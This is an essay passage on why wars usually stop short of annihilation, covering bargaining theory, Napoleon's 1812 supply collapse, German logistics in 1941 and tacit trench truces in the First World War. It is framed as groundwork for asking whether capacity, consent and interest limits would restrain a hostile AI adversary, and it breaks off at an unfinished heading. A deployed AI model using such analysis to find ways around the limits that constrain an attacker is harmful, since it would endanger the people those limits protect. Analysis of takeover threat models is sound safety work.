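# Why Wars Usually End Short of Annihilation, and Whether That Would Hold Against an AI Adversary

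## Why most wars end before one side is destroyed

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, distinguished war as a pure idea from war as it is actually fought. In the pure form, which he called absolute war, each side must answer the other's efforts with greater ones until one of them can no longer resist. He thought Napoleon had come close to it. Real wars mostly stop earlier, because governments fight for something specific, such as a province or a throne, and give up when the remaining gain no longer justifies the effort. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, read Clausewitz as holding that the prospect of a fight to the finish pushes the parties in a real war towards a settlement.

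A limit on war is anything that ends or caps the fighting before one side is destroyed. The known limits arose in wars between people, fought with human soldiers and human workers. An AI adversary here means one or more AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with those of people and can plan and do harm on a large scale. Whether each limit would also constrain such an adversary depends on what makes it work.

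### How long wars last, and how they end

*Logics of War* (Weisiger 2013) compiles data on 103 wars between states since the fall of Napoleon, counting a clash as a war if at least a thousand people died in battle. The median war lasted 120 days, but a few lasted years and raised the mean to 419 days. Battle deaths were even more skewed, with a median of 8,600 and a mean of about 243,000. The book also sorts wars by length and by intensity, the rate at which deaths accumulated.

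| Type of war | Share of wars | Share of battle deaths | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a year, low intensity | 43% | 2% | Falklands, Kosovo |
| Under a year, high intensity | 29% | 3% | Persian Gulf (1991), Russo-Finnish |
| Over a year, low intensity | 18% | 9% | Vietnam, Franco-Turkish |
| Over a year, high intensity | 10% | 86% | World Wars, Iran–Iraq |

Nearly three quarters of the wars ended within a year, and they account for 5% of the battle deaths. The wars that were both long and intense account for 86%. These figures leave out civilians who starved or were massacred, so a low number is not evidence that a conqueror spared anyone.

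The share of wars that end by negotiation is harder to measure. Weisiger coded a war as ending in conquest if one side's army surrendered whole, ceased to exist or had no means of resisting further. By that rule, 28 wars ended in conquest and the other 75, or 73%, in "settlement". Stricter and looser versions of the rule give settlement shares from 66% to 80%. But "settlement" here includes endings that nobody negotiated. In 1962, for example, China declared its border war with India over, and India stopped contesting the disputed land. The negotiated share must therefore be somewhat lower. Fearon (2007), drawing on older counts in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, says only that "most" wars between states and perhaps a third of civil wars end by negotiation.

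Civil wars also last much longer than wars between states. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* cites a count of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, of which 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Only six of 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted at least five years.

Conquest also differs from annihilation. Germany and Japan both count as conquered in 1945 under Weisiger's main rule, but most Germans and Japanese survived the war. This raises two separate questions, why most wars stop before either army collapses and why victors who could go on killing usually stop. Bargaining theories mainly address the first question.

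### The bargaining range

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared. The standard account of war as failed bargaining, set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), starts from this fact.

Suppose states A and B dispute a stretch of territory worth 1 to each of them. If they fight, A takes all of it with probability 0.7 and B takes all of it with probability 0.3. Fighting also causes losses worth 0.10 to A and 0.15 to B. War is then worth 0.7 − 0.10 = 0.60 to A and 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15 to B. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 0.60 to war, and B prefers any settlement that gives A less than 0.85, since B then keeps more than 0.15. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.60 and 0.85, known as the bargaining range, to fighting.

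In general, the range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, where p is A's chance of winning and c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs of fighting. Its width is the sum of those costs, here 0.25, so more destructive wars leave more room for a deal. Its position depends on the sides' relative strength. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.9, A would accept nothing below 0.80, and B would concede the entire prize rather than fight. Both sides do better with a settlement inside the range than with war, but the settlement can still be terrible for the weaker side.

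Fearon measures the costs of war relative to the value each government places on the stake, so his cost term, c, also reflects resolve. A government that cares intensely about the territory has a low c even if it expects heavy casualties, and a government that cares little has a high c.

The result needs fairly mild assumptions. There must be some true probability of victory, even if the two sides disagree about what it is. Leaders must not prefer an all-or-nothing gamble to a guaranteed share with the same average value. The prize must also be divisible. The result also rests on a stronger simplification, that each state is a single actor that bears the losses from its own wars. Fearon adopted it to isolate the problem, but granted that leaders who send others to die are very important in practice.

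### Why bargaining fails

Fearon gives three possible reasons why wars happen even if a bargaining range nearly always exists: private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes.

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and has reason to misstate. Suppose A still puts its chance of winning at 0.7, but B has a plan that A has not discovered and puts its own chance at 0.6. B now wants at least 0.45 of the prize, and A still wants at least 0.60. These demands add up to 1.05, so no division can satisfy both.

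Governments that disagree about who would win a war can't easily settle the question by sharing information, because a weak state gains by appearing strong, and a state with a good plan may ruin it by revealing it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew more about its own largely untested army. Warnings are hard to believe for the same reason. On 18 July 1914 the German secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. To be believed, a government has to do something that a bluffer would find too expensive or too dangerous, such as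 mobilising its army, and such steps can themselves bring on the war.

A commitment problem arises when a settlement that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it. This usually happens when power is shifting. Suppose the territory yields an income every year, and A's chance of winning a war will rise from 0.7 to 0.95 by next year. Fighting next year would be worth less than nothing to B (0.05 − 0.15), so A could then demand everything and B would give way. A could promise not to demand everything, but nobody could enforce the promise. Before the shift, A can hand over at most this year's income. If B fights now, it can expect a net 0.15 of the income every year. By the seventh year that adds up to more than A's best offer, so B will attack unless it discounts the future heavily.

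Powell traced several apparently different kinds of war to this one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. It operates when a state attacks to stop a rival's rise, when striking first carries a big military advantage, and when states dispute territory such as the Golan Heights, because whoever holds it will be stronger in the next dispute. A slow shift is less dangerous because the rising side can compensate the declining one as power shifts.

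Indivisible stakes are the least persuasive of the three reasons, and Fearon himself has doubts about them. When governments can't divide a stake, such as the throne of Spain, they can still pay each other, give way on another issue, or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done to allocate construction contracts. Weisiger observes that parties often call a stake indivisible and later divide it. The Free Aceh Movement in Indonesia insisted on independence for years and then accepted autonomy.

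Powell argues that indivisibility is actually a commitment problem. If the territory in the earlier example could not be split, a lottery that gave A all of it with probability 0.7 would be worth 0.70 to A and 0.30 to B, which is more than each expects from war. The obstacle is that the loser of the lottery could refuse to hand over the territory and fight instead.

Powell also describes a cause of war that the simple example leaves out, which is the cost of staying armed in peacetime. Each side must keep up an army to deter the other. If doing so for many years would cost more than a state expects eliminating the threat to cost, it may prefer to fight. Weisiger doubts that this explains many modern wars, because a war large enough to end the need for deterrence would itself be very costly.

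### How fighting ends some wars and not others

Fighting tends to remove the cause of a war that began over private information. In the earlier case, A put its chances at 0.7 and B put its own at 0.6. B loses the opening battle and lowers its estimate to 0.4, so it will now accept 0.25. A raises its estimate to 0.75 and its minimum demand to 0.65. The demands now add up to 0.90, so any settlement that gives A between 0.65 and 0.75 would suit both. Settlement becomes possible even though A demands more, because the battle lowered B's estimate by more than it raised A's.

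The political scientists R. Harrison Wagner and Branislav Slantchev have built formal models of this process. In Wagner's model (2000), as Fearon summarises it, the two sides trade offers, and each refusal carries a constant risk that one of them will win outright. In Slantchev's (2003), a round of fighting moves some territory without ending the war. A side that is unsure how strong its opponent is can start with a low offer and improve it, so that weaker opponents settle early and stronger ones hold out. It can learn about its opponent from both battles and refused offers.

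The war of 1859 between Austria and the alliance of France and Piedmont followed this course. Austria expected to overrun Piedmont before French help could arrive. Its opponents expected to take both Lombardy and Venetia. The fighting went badly for Austria, while the French grew more worried that Prussia would join the war against them. Within a few months, Austria gave up Lombardy but kept Venetia.

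The two sides learn more quickly from heavy fighting than from light fighting. Weisiger therefore expects wars caused by incomplete information to be long or intense, but not both. When he excluded wars that were probably caused by commitment problems, he found that more intense wars settled sooner. He reaches a similar conclusion about wars that leaders start for their own benefit. Such a leader has to persuade the public that the war is worth fighting, and defeats make that harder. Eventually the leader settles, a rival takes over and settles, or people stop obeying.

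None of this helps much with a commitment problem. B is fighting because A is rising, and after a year of indecisive battles A is still rising and still cannot make a binding promise. B cannot recover the lives and money it has lost, so if fighting made sense at the start, it still does. The war can end if B wins heavily enough to stop A's rise, if the decline B feared has already happened and there is nothing left to prevent, or if one army collapses. Weisiger points to Germany's fear of Russian growth before 1914. Germany's great victory at Tannenberg in the first weeks of the war did almost nothing to relieve that fear, because it left Russia's population and economic potential untouched. The fear eased only in 1918, when Russia, after years of defeats, gave up Poland, Ukraine, Finland and the Baltic lands at Brest-Litovsk.

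In a more extreme version, one side concludes that its enemy is aggressive by nature and would break any treaty, so it will accept only unconditional surrender. Weisiger counts four wars since 1816 in which a government sincerely held to that demand: the European and Pacific wars within the Second World War, the Iran–Iraq War, and the war in Paraguay in the 1860s. In his account, each began with an attack by a state that feared decline. The victim had not been planning what the attacker feared, so it took the attacker's stated motive for a pretext and concluded that the attacker was aggressive by nature.

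Weisiger's statistical test supports the broader claim, with some qualifications. Nobody can measure fear of decline directly, so he used the change in the two sides' relative power over the ten years before each war. Where that change was small, his model gives a median war length of under two months and less than a 1% chance of more than 100,000 battle deaths. Where it was large, the median rises to about half a year and the chance to about 10%. The measure is rough and misses the Crimean War, in which Britain feared a Russian seizure of Constantinople that had not yet happened. The relationship also falls short of conventional statistical significance without the control variables. Commitment-problem wars can also be short. The conventional phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, ended quickly because one side was so much stronger.

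Powell argues, against purely informational accounts, that learning more about an enemy can bring war closer. During the 1930s Britain and France offered Hitler larger and larger concessions, hoping to learn what would satisfy him. In Powell's reading, Britain fought when it had become fairly sure that nothing it was willing to concede would be enough.

### Fighting without making offers

The main objection to treating war as bargaining is that real belligerents often go for months or years without making a serious offer, meaning one that the other side might accept. Fearon considers this true of virtually all wars, civil and interstate. In most formal models of war as bargaining, however, the parties always have a serious offer on the table.

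His answer is that accepting an offer can be dangerous. A government may not know whether the rebels it faces are weak, in which case its army has some chance of destroying them each year, or strong, in which case it has none. It would like to make a modest offer that only weak rebels would take. But taking it reveals that they are weak, and since no court can hold the government to its word, the next offer will be worse. To make acceptance worthwhile, the government would have to offer so much up front that strong rebels would also accept, then go back to war. Economists call this a ratchet effect. Because the government cannot use offers to tell weak rebels from strong ones, it finds out by fighting.

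Each year that the rebels survive, they look stronger. Say the government starts out 80% sure that they are weak, and weak rebels have a 30% chance of being destroyed in any year. If the rebels are still in the field after five years, the government should be only about 40% sure. At some point the government does better to offer terms that even strong rebels would accept. Weak rebels would accept them too, so the government can't tell from their acceptance which type they are, and it has no new reason to go back on the terms. In this model, the war is a long stretch of nothing but fighting and then a sudden peace, unless the army destroys the rebels first. The fighting lasts longer on average when both sides lose little by it relative to what is at stake, as may be the case in a small insurgency far from the capital.

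Fearon and Jin later refined the argument, finding that how long a war lasts depends heavily on what the parties are uncertain about. If they are unsure only how much loss the enemy will tolerate, and can make offers in quick succession, war should end almost at once. But war can last for years if they are unsure of the enemy's military strength, even when both would keep any deal they struck. If they also can't commit to keeping a deal, long silences appear in the bargaining.

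This fits the record better than the idea of constant haggling. Fearon and Jin note that war aims often change surprisingly little in response to events on the battlefield. It also casts doubt on Weisiger's claim that wars over information must stay limited, because on their account both sides may learn slowly from such a war. So far the evidence is that a model matches some general patterns, and Fearon allows that simple overconfidence could produce similar ones. On either view, fighting eventually gives the two sides the information about strength that they lacked, but it does not make them trust each other.

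### Limits of capacity, consent and interest

Bargaining theory is most useful while both sides can still hurt each other. A disarmed population has almost no chance of winning and can do the victor very little harm, so the victor doesn't need to offer it anything. The survivors' fate then depends on what the victor can do, what its own people are willing to do for it, and what it wants.

A limit of capacity applies when an attacker wants to continue but runs out of supplies, reach or strength. A limit of consent applies when soldiers, killers or citizens refuse to go on, whatever their rulers have ordered. A limit of interest applies when the attacker has the means to continue and people willing to obey, but stops because it would lose more than it gained from further fighting or killing.

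These limits correspond only loosely to the arithmetic of A and B. Failing supplies lower an attacker's chance of winning. The costs that create the bargaining range are limits of interest. So is the value of a conquered people as workers or taxpayers, which gives a victor a reason to keep them alive after the bargaining is over. The basic model leaves out consent because it treats a state as one actor whose soldiers obey orders.

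In practice these limits often overlap. A starving army has reached a limit of capacity, and its soldiers are also more likely to desert. One way to distinguish the limits is to ask what the attacker would have needed to continue: more food and horses (capacity), more obedient soldiers (consent), or a bigger reward (interest). A limit of consent can restrain only an attacker that needs people to carry out its orders. Limits of capacity and interest can also restrain an attacker that doesn't, although how much depends on what it consumes and what it stands to lose.

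## Napoleon in Russia, 1812: when an attack outruns its supplies

Napoleon's invasion of Russia is the standard example of a limit of capacity. He invaded in June 1812 to force Tsar Alexander I back into the French trade blockade of Britain. He hoped to destroy the Russian army in one great battle and then dictate a peace. The Russians kept retreating, and he followed them for 900 km to Moscow. By the time he arrived in mid-September, he had lost about two thirds of his main army.

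### The army's strength at each stage

The best-known picture of the campaign is a chart that the French engineer Charles Joseph Minard published in 1869. He drew the army as a band that narrows from 422,000 men at the river Niemen, on the Russian frontier, to 100,000 at Moscow and 10,000 back at the Niemen. Some of the 422,000 turned off to guard the flanks and never went near Moscow, so the difference is not a count of the dead. Minard also simplified the march by drawing corps that had taken other roads as if they had been with Napoleon from the start.

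Historians put the whole invasion force, including later reinforcements, at 600,000 or more, and they count more survivors than Minard's chart suggests. History of War's *Napoleon's Russian Campaign of 1812* gives 93,000 men alive and still with the army at the start of 1813, and other estimates reach 120,000. Many had served on the flanks, for example in the north under Marshal Macdonald, whose force New World Encyclopedia's *French invasion of Russia* lists as 32,500 men, mostly Prussians.

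Following only the men who marched on Moscow makes it easier to see how quickly the army shrank. Clausewitz, who had served on the Russian side, did this in *On War* using the French historian Chambray's figures. The first two rows below come from *On War*, and the others combine later estimates.

| Date | Place | Men with Napoleon |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June | The Niemen | 301,000 |
| 15 August | Smolensk | 182,000 |
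| 7 September | Borodino, before the battle | about 130,000 |
| 14 September | Moscow | 90,000–100,000 |
| 24 October | Maloyaroslavets | about 108,000, with reinforcements |
| 26 November | The Berezina | 36,000–49,000, plus some 40,000 stragglers |
| Mid-December | The Niemen | about 10,000 |

Napoleon had detached 13,500 men by the time he reached Smolensk, so the drop to 182,000 means he had lost about 105,000 in 52 days. The only two significant engagements had caused at most 10,000 losses, by Clausewitz's estimate. The other 95,000 men, a third of the army, had fallen sick or dropped behind. This happened in summer, on roads that were mostly sand, and despite long halts at Vilnius and Vitebsk that gave stragglers time to catch up.

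By the time Napoleon reached Moscow, his total losses had reached 198,000 men. He lost about 10,000 at Smolensk and between 30,000 and 42,000 at Borodino, the one great battle of the advance. Including the earlier fighting, battle casualties came to 50,000 to 60,000, or between a quarter and a third of the total. Some of the rest were probably men left as garrisons along the road after Smolensk, whom Clausewitz does not count separately.

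Napoleon found Moscow deserted, and the city was soon on fire. He waited there five weeks for a peace offer that never came. Alexander had little reason to make one, because the Russian position improved each week. The Russians had lost at least 40,000 men at Borodino, yet by late October they had about 129,000 in the field against Napoleon's 108,000.

When Napoleon left Moscow, he tried to go home by a southern route where he hoped to find food. The Russians turned him back at Maloyaroslavets, and he had to retreat along the road that both armies had already stripped. French writers later blamed him for taking that road, a criticism Clausewitz called "sheer nonsense". Clausewitz argued that a retreating army has no time to gather food in hostile country, so it needs the depots along the road it came by, and that any other route would have destroyed the army sooner.

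Napoleon's army had already suffered most of its losses when snow and hard frost arrived in early November. The winter was still deadly for both sides. The Russian army that followed Napoleon left Kaluga with 120,000 men and reached Vilnius with 30,000, although few of the men it lost had died in combat.

### Disease, hunger and desertion

One common breakdown of the whole invasion force's losses is 100,000 killed in combat, 200,000 dead from other causes, 50,000 dead in captivity and 50,000 deserted. The desertions mean that consent was also a limit, though a smaller one. Nobody kept records good enough to separate deaths from hunger and deaths from disease, and the two causes often overlapped. Clausewitz observed that minor illnesses become fatal on the march because a sick soldier must drag himself along for miles behind his unit, when in a house he could rest.

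A mass grave found in Vilnius in 2001, which held about 3,000 of Napoleon's soldiers, provides some physical evidence of disease. According to *Head lice as vectors of pathogenic microorganisms*, researchers tested 72 teeth and found DNA from the typhus bacterium in four and from the trench fever bacterium in ten. Lice carry both diseases. *Historic and Prehistoric Epidemics* puts the share of infected soldiers at up to a third. But these men had survived until the last weeks of the retreat, so their teeth can't show what killed the 95,000 who disappeared before Smolensk.

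### Why the supplies failed

Napoleon filled depots in Poland and East Prussia and organised nearly 8,000 vehicles to carry food for 40 days, but the march to Moscow took 82 days.

Napoleon planned to take the rest of his food from the country, which had worked well before. Clausewitz calculated that in a moderately populated district, with roughly 35 to 50 people per square kilometre, an army of 150,000 could live for a day or two on the food the inhabitants had stored. It then had to move on or collect food from a wider area. In Russia some 300,000 men moved along almost a single road, through thinly settled land, shortly before the harvest. The units in front ate what little there was. The army could not spread out to forage because it had to stay concentrated in case the Russians turned to fight.

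Horses made the problem much worse. A horse's ration weighs about ten times as much as a man's. The first wave had some 450,000 men and 150,000 horses, so the horses needed more than three times as much food by weight as the men. Wagons could not bring that much from Poland, since the horses pulling them had to eat too. Horses also weaken sooner than men when food is short. As they died, Napoleon lost the cavalry that scouted and foraged for him, and the teams that pulled his guns and the wagons meant to bring the food that the empty countryside lacked.

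### The culminating point

In Book VII of *On War*, Clausewitz generalised from campaigns like this one. An attacking army starts out stronger than the defender and loses that advantage as it advances. At the culminating point, it has only enough strength left to defend itself. If the enemy makes peace before then, the attack has succeeded.

The attacker's surplus shrinks as it advances. Once the army crosses the frontier, it controls only the ground it occupies, so it has to leave men in towns and along roads. It must also besiege or watch the fortresses it passes, and Clausewitz thought a fortress near the supply line tied down at least twice as many men as its garrison. As the supply line gets longer, small bands can cut it from either side, and replacements have further to travel. Meanwhile the defender falls back towards its own depots and recruits, and the danger may rouse its people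 and bring in allies.

Clausewitz also listed what an attacker gains from success. The defender usually loses more men in battle, along with provinces and stores, and may lose heart. The attacker can also feed its army from the defender's territory. But captured provinces take time to yield anything useful, while garrison duty and sickness reduce the attacking army at once. He concluded that in most wars the advance uses up strength faster than conquest restores it.

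A commander can't easily tell when to stop, because he has to guess whether one more defeat will make the enemy collapse or fight harder. Pressing on sometimes works, as it did in 1806, when Prussia fell to Napoleon before his attack lost its strength. In Russia he took Moscow but failed to destroy the army, and Clausewitz thought the city was no use to him without destroying the army too. Clausewitz also thought momentum carried an attacker forward, and compared him to a horse pulling a load uphill, which finds it easier to keep going than to stop.

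Defence is normally the stronger form of war because the defender has prepared positions, friendly inhabitants and the option of waiting. An invader who goes too far into enemy territory wastes effort and, worse, has to defend himself with almost none of these advantages once he stops. Napoleon in Moscow had no fortified region behind him, and Russian peasants and Cossacks were attacking his foragers.

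### The loss-of-strength gradient

The economist Kenneth Boulding put the effect of distance into a simple form in *Conflict and Defense* (1962). He called it the loss-of-strength gradient. In its simplest version:

S = H − g × d

Here H is an army's strength at home, d is its distance from home, g is the strength it loses per kilometre, and S is the strength it has left.

For Napoleon's main army, H is 287,500 after subtracting the 13,500 detached men. The army lost 198,000 men over 900 km, so g is 220 men per kilometre. The formula gives 172,000 men at Smolensk, 525 km along the road, where the actual number was 182,000. It gives 120,000, about the size of the Russian army at Borodino, after about 760 km, and Borodino is at about 790 km. By this rough measure, Napoleon lost his numerical advantage just before the battle he had sought.

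The fit is less impressive than it looks, because g comes from the losses at Moscow and only the Smolensk figure tests it. Distance is also a proxy, mainly for time, hunger and exhaustion. In eight weeks of 1813, General Yorck's Prussian corps lost 16,000 of its 40,000 men to causes other than combat while marching back and forth within Silesia and Saxony. The gradient can also change. Boulding noted that forward bases make it less steep, and later argued that cheap transport, aircraft and missiles had greatly reduced its importance. Kieran Webb replied in 2007 that the reduction was temporary, since air power had not replaced ground forces stationed near the fighting.

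### The German invasion of 1941

Germany faced the same supply problem when it invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, even with railways and trucks. Megargee's *Rejecting Catastrophe* puts the force at 3 million Germans and half a million allies, with 600,000 vehicles and 625,000 horses. Their objectives lay 1,000 to 1,500 km away, and Soviet railways used a different gauge. German planners also overestimated the number of Soviet units near the frontier by 30 to 50%. Much of the Red Army was elsewhere, so the Germans could not destroy most of it at the frontier.

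The military historian Martin van Creveld argued in *Supplying War* that the German plan to invade the USSR in 1941 was impossible from the start. As the website Weapons and Warfare summarises him, each of the three army groups had one railway line to supply it, and trucks were supposed to do the rest. The fleet included 2,000 different types of vehicle, many of them taken from occupied countries. Supplying an advance to Moscow by road would have required at least ten times as many trucks. In the north, van Creveld thought the best chance to take Leningrad came in mid-July, but the tanks missed it because they had to wait for supplies, according to Weapons and Warfare's *1941 USSR's railway system*.

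More recent work disputes the details. Davie (2024) reports that the Germans had converted 16,000 km of track by August and were already unloading supplies at Orsha, most of the way to Smolensk. He attributes the later supply problems to unrepaired signals and locomotive depots, which kept the Germans from running enough trains, and to a campaign that lasted much longer than planned. Both accounts describe a limit on capacity, but they differ on whether a better-run railway could have moved that limit further east.

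An army's limited capacity to advance protects only the people it cannot reach. The Germans stopped short of Moscow in December, but millions of Soviet civilians and prisoners of war died behind German lines.

### Conquerors who lived off the land

One objection is that some conquerors went much further than Napoleon. In the thirteenth century the Mongols rode from Mongolia to Hungary and overran most of the Russian principalities, partly in winter.

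Each Mongol rider brought several horses, which ate grass instead of grain, and the herds provided milk and meat. The army could therefore supply itself as it crossed the steppe, and distance alone did little to weaken it. It could also scatter to graze and regroup to fight. The Russian princes were divided, and they had no single army that could retreat into the interior and rebuild there, as Alexander's did in 1812. How far an attacker can go depends on whether it can find or make what it consumes in the places it conquers. The same would apply to an AI adversary, which needs electricity and chips instead of fodder. The Mongols may have reached this limit in Hungary, which they left in 1242, but historians still disagree about whether they left because pasture was short or because the Great Khan Ögedei had died.

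Napoleon's record supports this explanation. Clausewitz noted that French armies had marched from the Rhine to the Vistula without going hungry, living mostly off the inhabitants. Napoleon used the same method in 1812, but Russia had fewer people to take food from, and the war did not end after a few weeks.

The Mongols also replaced their losses with conquered people. Clausewitz thought that invaders could rarely do this, and that captured provinces were less able to supply men than anything else. Genghis Khan did it by breaking up defeated tribes and distributing their men among units under commanders loyal to him. Napoleon also recruited foreign troops, who made up about half of his invasion force, but he left the Prussian and Austrian armies intact under their own officers and rulers. On 30 December 1812 Yorck, who commanded the Prussians under Macdonald, signed a truce with the Russians,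 and within a year both Prussia and Austria were fighting France.

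## Truces between the trenches, 1914–1918

The armies on the Western Front had enough food and shells to fight for four years, yet in many places soldiers on both sides stopped trying to kill each other. They did this against orders and mostly without speaking to the other side. Their truces limited the fighting because the soldiers withheld their consent, but they did so only partly and in secret, staying at their posts and pretending to fight.

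By the end of 1914 the two sides faced each other along a line of trenches from the Belgian coast to the Swiss border, which World History Encyclopedia's *Trench Warfare on WWI's Western Front* measures at 765 km. Battles such as Verdun and the Somme took up only a small part of the war there. Pan Macmillan's summary of Tony Ashworth's *Trench Warfare 1914-18*, the main study of the truces, puts small-scale fighting at 90% of soldiers' time in combat. Ashworth, a British sociologist, published the study in 1980, using diaries, letters and memoirs from almost all of the 57 British divisions and a smaller amount of French and German material. The political scientist Robert Axelrod retold many of Ashworth's examples in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) and built a theory on them.

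### How the truces worked

Some of the earliest truces began at mealtimes. In November 1914 a non-commissioned officer noticed that the front was quiet when the rations came up after dark, presumably because the enemy was fetching food too. After a couple of nights the ration parties were laughing and talking on their way back. Heavy rain also stopped the fighting, and sometimes nobody started again when the weather improved. Other units made open agreements by shouting or signalling. In one sector the hour from 8 to 9 a.m. was for "private business", and snipers on both sides did not fire at places marked with a flag. Commanders court-martialled several soldiers and punished whole battalions, after which spoken agreements became rare.

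Unspoken truces lasted longer than spoken ones. In the summer of 1915 one soldier reflected that his side could easily shell the road behind the German trenches, which must be full of ration wagons and water carts. The Germans would then shell the road behind his, so mostly neither side fired. Restraint at one hour of the day could spread to other hours, and units copied their neighbours.

Soldiers still had to appear to be fighting, so in many sectors gunners fired a fixed number of shells at the same targets at the same times. After a day or two in the line, a Colonel Jones knew to the minute when and where the next German shell would fall, and he took risks that looked big to visiting staff officers. A German soldier remembered a British "evening gun" that fired at seven and always hit the same spot. Some of his comrades crawled out beforehand to watch the shell burst. Headquarters could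 count this shelling as aggression, even though its regularity let the men opposite avoid it.

Each side also showed the other it could do more harm. German snipers fired at one spot on a cottage wall until they cut a hole in it, and artillery crews occasionally fired a few very accurate shots. When one side broke the local rules, the other often hit back two or three times as hard. A British soldier wrote that his unit used rifle grenades only when the Germans got particularly noisy, because the Germans fired back three for every one. Axelrod thinks these exchanges usually died down because the side that started one did not try to outdo the reply, and because many shots missed.

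Gunners had less reason to keep a truce, since the enemy could not easily hit them. The infantry gave their own artillery observers treats and asked them not to start trouble. Ashworth also describes how infantry under shellfire persuaded their own gunners to shell the opposing infantry, who then pressed their own gunners to stop. This worked better than firing at the distant guns. *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (Northcott and Alexandrova, 2015) cites the method as an example of the soldiers' sophistication.

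Some soldiers came to feel an obligation to the men opposite. Once, when British and Saxon troops were standing on their parapets, a salvo of German shells sent everyone diving for cover. A Saxon then climbed back up to apologise and blamed "that damned Prussian artillery".

Even so, most of the front had no truce at any given time. Ashworth estimated from regimental and other archives that truces held about a quarter of the time. They were overwhelmingly between ordinary units, because elite units had different attitudes and incentives.

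The Christmas truce of 1914 is much better known than the tacit truces, partly because it was so visible. Soldiers left their trenches, met in no man's land and talked. Jones, in *Understanding the 1914 Christmas Truce*, counts as many as a hundred eyewitness accounts, from the French sector as well as the British. Lafon, in *Christmas Truce*, treats it as one episode in a broader effort by soldiers to limit the violence. Soldiers held similar meetings in November 1915 and again that Christmas, according to Bristol Radical History Group's *The Christmas Truce(s)*. Officers could easily see and forbid these open meetings, but tacit truces could last much longer because they looked like fighting from a distance.

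### Reciprocity as a repeated game

Axelrod argued that two units in a quiet sector were in a prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if neither had. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

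The players in Axelrod's version are battalions of about a thousand men. Each can shoot to kill or deliberately shoot to miss, which counts here as holding fire. He ranked the outcomes for the trenches without giving them numbers, but the scores from his well-known computer tournaments follow the same ranking:

| A battalion's score | Enemy holds fire | Enemy shoots to kill |
|---|---|---|
| It holds fire | 3 | 0 |
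| It shoots to kill | 5 | 1 |

Shooting to kill earns a battalion more whether or not the enemy does the same because, Axelrod argues, it weakens an enemy the battalion may have to face in a major battle later. Two battalions that met only once would therefore both shoot to kill, and each would get 1 point instead of the 3 it would get if both held back.

Battalions that meet repeatedly can respond to what the enemy did before. In the strategy called tit for tat, a player holds fire at first and then copies the other side's previous move. Let w be the chance, after each encounter, that the two sides will meet again. If both play tit for tat, each can expect a total of

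3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w)

A battalion that always shoots at an enemy playing tit for tat gets 5 once and 1 every time after that, for a total of 5 + w / (1 − w). Holding fire is at least as good if w is 1/2 or more. A cleverer battalion would shoot, hold fire while the enemy retaliated, and shoot again once the enemy stopped. It would score 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for a total of 5 / (1 − w²). Holding fire is at least as good as this if 3(1 + w) is at least 5, so w must be 2/3 or more.

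Tit for tat responds only to the last move, so the best reply to it is always to hold fire throughout, to shoot throughout or to alternate. If the chance of meeting again is at least two thirds, tit for tat is therefore stable, meaning that neither side can gain by dropping it while the other keeps to it.

| Chance of meeting again | Tit for tat | Always shoot | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6 | 6 | 6.7 |
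| 2/3 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 9/10 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |

If the chance of another encounter is always two thirds, two units will meet only three times on average. In the first months of the war, when the armies were on the move, a unit could not count on meeting the same enemy even that often. In the trenches it could, and Axelrod thought this was why truces were common there but rare in most other wars.

But constant shooting is also stable, because against an enemy who always shoots, holding fire earns 0 and shooting earns 1. The arithmetic explains how a truce could last, but it does not show that one would begin. In his memoir, *A Passion for Cooperation*, Axelrod acknowledges the general problem that repeated games allow a great many outcomes.

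### How commanders broke the truces

Generals on both sides believed that only constant attacks would win the war. The Allies pursued attrition and counted even equal losses as progress, because they expected Germany to run out of men first. Commanders could enforce almost any order if they could see the result, including an order to leave the trenches and charge, but they could not see whether a man was aiming to miss. One unit kept a coil of enemy wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove it had patrolled no man's land.

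Raids were much harder to fake, and according to Ashworth, soldiers could not turn them into a harmless routine as they had done with shelling. Parties of ten to two hundred men attacked the enemy's trenches with orders to kill or capture whoever was there. Raids brought back prisoners when they succeeded and left casualties when they failed. Both sides were nervous afterwards, because the raiders expected revenge but did not know when or where it would come, and their victims did not know whether more raids would follow. Headquarters could also order the reply and decide its size, so the exchanges no longer died down by themselves.

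The soldiers understood the problem. One of them wrote a story in which British troops, who need a prisoner or a corpse to satisfy headquarters, offer the Germans money and a stray dog if someone will volunteer to be captured. The Germans refuse, but hand over the body of a dead comrade in return for a promise to bury him decently, which lets the British report a raid that never took place.

According to Axelrod, the British command initially introduced raiding to show the French that it was doing its share, not to end the truces. Northcott and Alexandrova point out that Ashworth also blames the truces' breakdown on tunnelling under enemy trenches and friction between front-line troops and the rest of the army. Most of the front had no truce even before raiding increased.

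Commanders also moved units regularly, which should have made truces harder to keep. A battalion changed places with one behind the line about every eight days, and larger formations moved at longer intervals. Eight days is well above the threshold of three encounters if each day counts as one, but a battalion that knew it was leaving the next day could shoot and let its successors take the retaliation. If both sides expected that, they would have had less reason to hold fire the day before, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier day, back to the first.

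Rotating troops was not usually enough by itself to end a truce. The departing men explained the local rules to their replacements, sometimes saying little more than that the Germans would leave them alone if they left the Germans alone. A battalion that swapped places with the one behind it could also expect to return. A truce could therefore continue in a sector after the men who had started it were gone.

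### Was there a dilemma at all?

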